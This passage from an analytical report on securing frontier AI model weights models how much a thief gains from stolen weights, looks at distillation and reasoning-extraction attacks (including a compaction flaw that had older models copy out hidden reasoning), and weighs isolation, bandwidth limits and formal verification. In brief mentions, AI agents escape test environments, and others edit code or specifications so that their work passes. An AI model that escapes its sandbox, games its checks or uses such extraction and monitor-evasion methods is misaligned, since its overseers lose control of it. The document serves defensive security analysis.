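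The thief may also lack the software that runs the model. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing*, a discussion on LessWrong, one person guesses that making the weights alone work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the architecture is. But contributors expect that anyone who can steal the weights can steal at least part of the code. The tools that let a model carry out attacks are easier to get, since anyone can download a framework such as PentAGI.

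Stolen weights reveal little about how to build the next model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that they show the architecture but few other research insights, unless the developer has trained the model on such insights. The thief therefore has a single model, which loses value as other models improve.

### How long the thief stays ahead

Suppose public models normally match a laboratory's model after five months, which is within AISI's range of four to seven. Suppose also that a thief copies the model on the first day and needs a month to put it to use. The thief then has about four months with a better model than anyone can download.

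More generally, let *L* be the number of months that public models take to catch up, *s* the model's age in months when the thief copies it, and *d* the time needed to put it to use. The thief's gain in months is

*L* − *s* − *d*.

Stealing a three-month-old model gives the thief a one-month lead over public models, and stealing a four-month-old model gives none. The newest model is therefore the most attractive target, and an unreleased one is even more attractive because AISI counts its lag from release. The lead also depends on how long the thief takes to write the missing software. A thief who needs five months to write it gets no lead over public models.

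A theft on the first day cuts the laboratory's head start over this attacker from five months to one. If the laboratory's backlog of flaws halves every 1.5 months, 63 per cent of the flaws are still open when the head start ends, compared with 10 per cent without the theft. If the backlog halves every three months, the shares are 79 and 31 per cent.

Suppose the laboratory's best model improves steadily and a thief repeatedly steals the latest version. The thief is one month behind the laboratory when a stolen model starts working. The gap then grows by a month every month until it reaches five months, when public models are as good as the stolen one. The table gives the thief's average lag over a long period.

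| Time between thefts | Average lag behind the laboratory |
|---|---|
| No thefts | 5 months |
| 12 months | 4.3 months |
| 6 months | 3.7 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 month | 1.5 months |

As thefts become more frequent, the lag approaches the time the thief needs to put each stolen model to use. That time would probably shrink too, because the thief could reuse most of the software. One theft a year reduces the average lag only slightly, but the thief can choose to attack in the first weeks after each theft, when the lag is smallest.

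A pause in the laboratory's progress prolongs the harm from a theft. Suppose the laboratory stops improving its models for three months after the theft, perhaps to rebuild its systems. The thief's model matches the laboratory's from the end of the first month to the end of the third. After five months, the laboratory leads by two months of progress instead of five. If the developers of public models paused for the same three months, the thief would stay ahead of public models for seven months instead of four.

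OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The pause was too short to matter much in the example. OpenAI used it to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A pause after a theft would do less harm if the laboratory spent it on similar repairs, since a stolen model is less useful against a system with fewer flaws.

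### Does one theft make the next easier?

A thief might use a stolen model to steal its successor, then use the successor to steal the one after that. In the extreme case, the laboratory would never regain its lead.

Let *q* be the chance that a thief with a stolen model manages another theft before the model loses its edge. If *q* is the same each time, the average number of thefts in the chain, including the first, is

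1 / (1 − *q*).

Suppose a thief would have a 5 per cent chance of stealing the next model with public models alone, and the stolen model doubles that to 10 per cent. The average chain grows only from 1.05 to 1.11 thefts. A 50 per cent chance gives an average of two thefts, and a 90 per cent chance gives ten. The feedback is therefore a serious danger only if the stolen model raises the thief's chance of success to a high level.

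For the theft to remove much of the laboratory's advantage, the stolen model would have to make the thief a much better hacker than public models do. Vals's test on simulated corporate networks suggests only a modest difference between them. Weak groups have the most to gain, but a group able to steal a frontier model is unlikely to be weak. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee says it is very unlikely that better models could enable many low-skilled groups to attack laboratories and steal weights, but possible if AI strongly favours attack. A state could also pass its stolen model to criminals, who would gain more from it than the state would.

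Better hacking must then bring the thief closer to the weights. AISI's five-step path through its own cloud platform shows that a good model can use one researcher's account to gain much wider access. A model would help less with recruiting an employee or tampering with a chip. The stolen model would probably help the thief most in avoiding detection, if the laboratory still uses that model as a monitor.

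The last step, sending the weights out, depends least on the thief's skill. A thief with a better model still faces the same cap on outgoing data, and Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that such caps are relatively simple to enforce. The thief would have to find a flaw in the equipment that enforces the cap, or a route around it.

If the laboratory discovers the theft, it can close the route the thief used, so the next attempt may be harder even with a better model. Banerjee suggests that attackers may have only "one chance", though he would not be surprised if they had many. If the laboratory does not notice, the thief can return by the same route and may not need a better model. A series of thefts could therefore result from one undiscovered back door, without any feedback.

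### What the laboratory keeps

The laboratory can still read all of its own source code. In the Windows study, GPT-6 Sol found far fewer flaws without readable code, so a thief with the same model is at a disadvantage when attacking private software. But an intruder who reached the weights has probably copied some code too. The laboratory regains that part of its advantage only as it rewrites the copied code or repairs its flaws.

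The laboratory's advantage in knowing its own network survives the theft better because the laboratory can change the network. It can replace credentials, move the weights to other machines and rebuild the accounts the intruder used, so that what the thief learned about the network becomes out of date. The laboratory can also search a copy of its systems without hiding, while the thief has to search the real ones without being noticed.

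A thief and a laboratory with the same weights can still differ greatly in ability if one has more computing power. In the Lyptus study, a larger token budget let one model complete much longer hacking tasks. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. A laboratory that used even part of that for defence could search for vulnerabilities far more thoroughly than most thieves. Its advantage is smaller against a thief who concentrates on one service, because the laboratory has to search everything.

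The laboratory regains the rest of its lead by building newer models, provided the thief cannot steal those too. In the steady example, it gains a month on the thief every month. Real progress comes in jumps, so the laboratory may have no lead in raw ability for some weeks and then regain several months' lead in a day.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, without stealing the weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the original model the "teacher" and the copy the "student". The most useful training material is the teacher's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers. This reasoning includes abandoned approaches and corrections that the final answer leaves out, so laboratories normally show customers only a summary of it.

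In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, 23 million to Moonshot, 12 million to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Z.ai and 400,000 to Xiaomi. The total, about 190 million, is almost 12 times the February figure, though the periods and companies differ. US security agencies made similar accusations against six companies in September and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

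Z.ai's campaign matters most here because it targeted hacking ability. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges and tried to collect Claude Fable's solutions. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai turned to another American laboratory's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 became one of the strongest open-weight models at cyber tasks, but nobody has measured how much of that ability came from distillation.

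Blocking hacking questions may not stop a distilled model from gaining dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic reports that in its own research this could happen even when the exchanges contained little about hacking, but it gives no figures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes training copies of one student model either on what users normally see or on that plus the teacher's exact reasoning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the students that saw the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and kept their advantage after further training when they had larger computing budgets. This is good evidence that hidden reasoning carries extra cyber ability, though the summary of the results does not include the size of the effect.

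Attackers have found several ways to obtain that reasoning. Laboratories send it encrypted to the customer's computer, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. In the summer of 2026, researchers gave one model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. OpenAI also detected about 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* says the requests did not necessarily succeed.

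OpenAI blocked the use of weaker models in August, but the security company Xint found a way around the block. OpenAI's compaction feature shortens a long conversation into an encrypted item. Xint had GPT-5.6 Sol work through a problem and used compaction to put the hidden reasoning into such an item. It then passed the item to two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and told them to copy out exactly what they had received. This recovered the reasoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, three days before Xint published it. Xint did not report training a model on the recovered reasoning, so the case does not show how much ability a model would have gained from it.

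OpenAI has since made extraction harder. In its automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker could partly compensate by making more attempts. Alibaba's campaign against Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at a 0.2 per cent success rate, that many attempts would yield about 6,000 pieces of reasoning daily. However, a campaign that large would be easier to notice, and OpenAI's success rates apply only to the attacks it chose to test.

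Distillation has so far left the student model behind its teacher. *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* (The Indian Express) reports that Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some questions, but that researchers could not establish distillation as the cause. Moonshot denies that K3 came from distillation. Whether or not it did, AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind the leading American models at attacking systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation reliably lets China follow even faster. If so, the measured lag of four to seven months already includes the effect, and subtracting it again from a laboratory's head start would count it twice.

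Stolen weights are also ideal for training a new model, because the thief can read all of the stolen model's reasoning, ask it as many questions as the hardware allows, and train the new model on the answers. A company that builds its own models could therefore benefit from the theft for longer than the four months in the example.

### Temporary use of a stolen account

An intruder with a stolen account can immediately use the model for anything its safeguards don't block, until the laboratory revokes access. Anthropic describes criminals who stole customers' keys to its models and used one for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company. The contractors' workers who gained access to Mythos Preview in April kept it for about two weeks.

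By the earlier measure, three weeks of access provides less than a fifth of the four months gained by stealing the weights. But the intruder needs neither a data centre nor the missing software, and a single break-in can take only hours. After losing access, the intruder can still use any exploits the model has written and keep its answers for distillation, but cannot request more. The laboratory also has a record of the requests that it can check.

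### After a theft

A laboratory that discovers a theft should first close the route the thief used, then stop relying on the stolen model to detect intruders. Replacing it may reduce performance only slightly. In Tsegai and colleagues' triage tests, a small open-weight model did almost as well as GPT-4.1 when used in the same system. The thief could download and study an open-weight replacement too, so the laboratory would do better with a newer model or one it has retrained privately. Some disguises that get past the stolen model might also get past related models, which is a reason to use a different model family for at least one monitor.

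The laboratory should keep using the stolen model to search for flaws, because the results help predict what the thief will find. It can run the model repeatedly on its own code and on the outside software it uses, and repair the flaws it finds before any other flaws. It can also warn its suppliers and give them access to the model, since they face the same thief without the laboratory's private information.

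A developer can recognise its stolen model if the thief publishes it or sells access. Banerjee suggests training the model to react to a secret passphrase, which the developer could type into a suspected copy. This would not expose a spy who keeps the model private, and further training might remove the reaction.

No laboratory appears to have published a plan for what to do after its weights are stolen, though some may have confidential ones. *Deployment corrections* (2023) sets out contingency plans for models that prove dangerous after release, but a developer cannot restrict or withdraw a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. To prepare for theft, a laboratory would have to select replacement monitoring models in advance and test them regularly. Otherwise it would have to choose between watching for the thief with a model the thief can study and switching to one its staff have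 never used for monitoring.

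## Can AI defence replace isolation and access limits?

An attacker who has copied a laboratory's monitoring model can practise on it until they can evade it, but practice won't help them use a network connection that the laboratory has removed. Code auditing and alert triage find problems, whereas structural controls close whole routes to the weights, even if nobody notices the intruder. The table lists the main structural controls. "Standing access" means permission that is always on, rather than granted for a single task.

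| Structural control | What it removes | What an attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated ("air-gapped") network | Connections to the internet | Carrying data across by hand; recruiting staff |
| Few people with standing access | Most accounts as a way to the weights | Deceiving or impersonating one of the few |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Sending data to an address of the thief's choice | Misusing an approved address; attacking the equipment that blocks traffic |
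| Hardware protection | Reading the weights from a compromised machine's memory | Physical attacks; altered chips |
| Software proved correct | Flaws that would break the proved property | Anything outside the proof |

### Why a better model matters less

In the earlier example, ten of a system's 200 flaws remained after repairs, and an attacker whose model found 10 per cent of flaws had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If isolation puts nine of those ten out of an outsider's reach, the chance falls to 10 per cent. If the attacker's model improves until it finds 30 per cent of flaws, the chance rises to 97 per cent without isolation, but only to 30 per cent with it. To leave only one flaw by auditing alone, the defender would have to find 199 of the 200.

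Access limits work similarly. According to The Next Web, the flaw that gave contractors' workers a key to Anthropic's models had existed for several weeks before an outside tip exposed it in April 2026. If the key had worked only for the workers' assigned models, they could not have used it to reach Mythos Preview, even while nobody at Anthropic knew of the flaw.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies this reasoning to outgoing data. It calls for hardware that limits bandwidth and so can "prevent weight exfiltration, even if attempts go undetected". The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output the laboratory needs to send. A laboratory that sent its customers 250 billion tokens of text a day, or 1 TB at about four bytes per token, could not tightly limit bandwidth on the same connection. The standard is mainly meant for a laboratory whose models do most of their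 work internally, on AI research. It also suggests ways to send less, such as removing a model's reasoning from its replies before they leave the protected area.

Structural controls also spare staff some hard decisions, because nobody has to decide whether to cut a connection that was never open. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring methods that work on office networks may be infeasible at the data speeds of AI data centres. Shutting down machines there to contain an intruder also loses valuable computing time.

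Better models can still weaken some structural controls. The SL5 design links separate sites through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. But if a model broke an encryption method that both devices used, the second would add no protection. According to Daily Sabah, the US National Security Agency in late 2026 described unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies as a "significant threat" to encryption. Officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

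### Anthropic's hardening drive

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic gives three reasons. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring could not handle. It was also adding infrastructure so fast that a security operation of fixed capacity would fall behind.

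Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to help. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic lists six results. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so a program can contact an outside address only if the company has allowed it. Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate, which makes it harder for an intruder on one machine to request data from another. The company also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, retired old configurations and shared services, and tightened the isolated environments in which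 its programs run. The sixth result, fuller records of activity on individual machines, is the only one that helps it notice intruders.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic did not expect AI defence to be enough. It already had Mythos Preview and was using its models to look for weaknesses in its isolated environments, but when it judged that its defences were falling behind, it mostly removed access routes. It is unclear how much this helped, because Anthropic does not say how many accounts lost access or how the changes performed against test attacks.

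The drive also missed the evaluations from which Claude models later reached real companies. Anthropic admits that in those evaluations it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, so one mistake left the models connected to the internet. At OpenAI, agents got out through the only connection their test environment allowed.

Isolation therefore needs regular testing, which AI is well suited to do. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check the settings before every evaluation. The evaluators should also have the model under test try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. If it escapes, the laboratory can close the route it used, though a failed attempt does not prove that the environment is secure.

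### Isolated networks, from doubt to prototypes

In February 2026 Anthropic proposed a "mock secure research environment", in which it would do a very small version of its main work under extreme security. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its published targets, the environment would include isolated networks with a few limited remote connections, and would show how much the security measures reduced productivity. Anthropic also considered assessing AI-assisted security tools. In April it chose the secure environment, along with a way to verify that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. Anthropic was already using AI tools in its ordinary security work, so the choice does not mean it had lost interest in them.

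On 5 May Anthropic postponed the first phase of the isolation project from 15 May to 30 September so that the people involved could work on the company's general hardening. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

By 19 October Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running work in them, mainly to measure how much they reduced productivity. It had also listed the controls it needed and begun adding them to its live systems. It planned to put inference systems, the machines that run trained models, into isolated environments "in the near future", but gave no date. It did not publish the productivity loss, which other laboratories would need to know to judge whether to follow.

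The October plan only partly resolves the doubts raised in May. Inference is probably easier to isolate than research because its software changes less often and handles a narrow range of requests, while researchers constantly rewrite their programs and bring in outside software and data. Isolating inference would protect the weights stored on inference machines, but training and research systems also hold copies.

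### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that wrote the standard, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its main argument for starting now is that secure buildings and suitable chips take years to prepare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* argues more generally that laboratories must prevent hostile states from taking over AI systems as those systems become more autonomous.

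Under the standard, the network for the most sensitive models has no outside connections. Machines that can read the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each inside one building, and run only software that the laboratory has tested and signed. Staff cannot bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones into the protected areas. Transfers too large for the bandwidth limit must use encrypted physical media.

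That last rule could be very expensive for a laboratory that trains one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange large updates. The standard suggests carrying some updates between sites once a day, but calls the idea speculative and says such training may prove infeasible. Today's chips also fall short, because some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks.

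The objection to SL5 is therefore mostly about time and cost. A laboratory that tried to reach it within a year or two might have to stop training new models or sharply restrict their use while its competitors carried on. The same engineers could instead close many ordinary security gaps, which would also help against sabotage and the theft of research methods. Anthropic's decision in May followed this reasoning. But a laboratory that always puts quicker repairs first may never start on the buildings and chips, where the Task Force's warning about lead times is persuasive.

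Other critics doubt that isolation would hold. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on a similar set of safeguards, points out that Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, crossed an air gap, and adds that an attacker may need little bandwidth. Supporters of SL5 recognise part of the problem. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists access to air-gapped networks among the possible attacks. Still, getting terabytes out through a gap that people cross with a few inspected drives is much harder than getting a small, destructive program in, which is all Stuxnet required. The objection is stronger for passwords and research ideas, which take up little space.

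### Do the laboratories do enough?

Both companies can improve their security a good deal without solving the hard problems of SL5. RAND (2024) recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, authorising fewer people to use them, and adopting confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a program is using it. Laboratories had not widely adopted these measures, but RAND thought they could within a year. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls and estimates that a laboratory could introduce them in six to 12 months. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as the Financial Times reported, any remaining gap to SL3 probably reflects priorities more than missing technology.

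Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News identifies Brianna Rosen as research director of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that studied giving defenders early access to models. She wants isolated systems and fewer employees with access, and argues that the companies also need government help, including classified threat assessments and security expertise. Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments had to keep cooperating on the problem.

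The case for a legal requirement is that a laboratory suffers all of the loss from slower research but only part of the harm from a theft, since its model could be used against anyone. A separate RAND study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that government agencies and industry groups created them because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. A legal requirement would also reduce the disadvantage that a laboratory faces when it slows down, though only against rivals under the same law.

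Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that all frontier developers guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why a company would not try very hard to do what it thinks everyone should have to do. Competition is part of the answer, but it does not justify delaying measures that take little effort, such as removing access that people no longer use.

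Draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, advises AI data centres to use several layers of protection and "sometimes physical air-gapping", according to the legal summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. This advice mainly concerns sensitive training data and does not oblige laboratories to isolate their model weights.

A company may not be able to provide some protections alone. The SL5 standard leaves open whether private vetting of staff can be good enough against a state, or whether laboratories need government clearances. AI monitoring cannot resolve this question because it covers what staff do at work, not whom they meet elsewhere.

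### Can AI make structural protection cheaper?

Brockman expects AI to change the economics of security in defenders' favour, but he still calls isolation, monitoring and safe patching "more important than ever". OpenAI has started to train models to write "superhumanly secure" code, and hopes to eliminate some kinds of flaw from new software. Brockman also thinks that models' mathematical skill will make formal verification practical where people have found it intractable.

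Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. An engineer writes a specification, for example that no request without a valid login can read a certain file. A person or model then writes a proof that the code satisfies it, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step. A proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas tests try only some. A proof could rule out some of the bad patches that passed every automatic test in the DARPA contest study.

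Machine-checked proof suits AI because the laboratory does not have to trust the model that writes the proof. If the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Once a correct proof exists, an attacker with a better model cannot make it false. The obstacle has been labour. Specialists spent years on the proof for seL4, an operating-system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

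Brockman's essay does not name any OpenAI service with such a proof or give the cost of producing one, so his claim remains a forecast. His website is a small example of AI making structural changes easier. The model removed an insecure code library and moved the site to a different host, but a simple personal site has no research staff whose work these changes could interrupt. AI could also write the narrow permissions that Shlegeris proposed, though research staff would still have to accept them.

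Rewriting software in a safer language is a less demanding way to remove flaws. Languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory, a common source of serious flaws in C. This could help where auditing is weakest, since most of the flaws that every model missed in the test by Simecek and colleagues were in C. The laboratory would still need audits, because most of the flaws that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP, which already prevent most memory errors, and a safer language would not remove flaws like these. A model that translates old code may also change what the code does, so the laboratory would have to test the new version thoroughly.

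A proof covers only what its specification describes, so the checker can accept a program that breaks a rule the specification omits. A model might also weaken the specification to make the proof easier, much as Cloudflare's agents edited code to make their exploits work. People therefore have to review the specification and its assumptions, including those about the hardware and the tools that turn source code into a running program.

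A proof of the code is also no better than an audit at protecting against stolen credentials, staff who misuse their permissions, or a chip that leaks information through its power use. AISI's five-step path through its cloud platform depended on how permissions combined, so proving each program correct separately might not have closed it.

Proofs are most practical for small, critical components, such as the software that enforces a bandwidth limit or checks signatures. The SL5 standard, for example, describes how a laboratory could restrict its chips to programs verified not to leak data, alone or together, because an intruder may be able to steal data by combining operations that a chip permits individually. This would avoid waiting for new hardware but would make the laboratory's own software more complicated. Isolation makes such proofs easier, because an enclave that runs only a few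 programs has much less code to verify.
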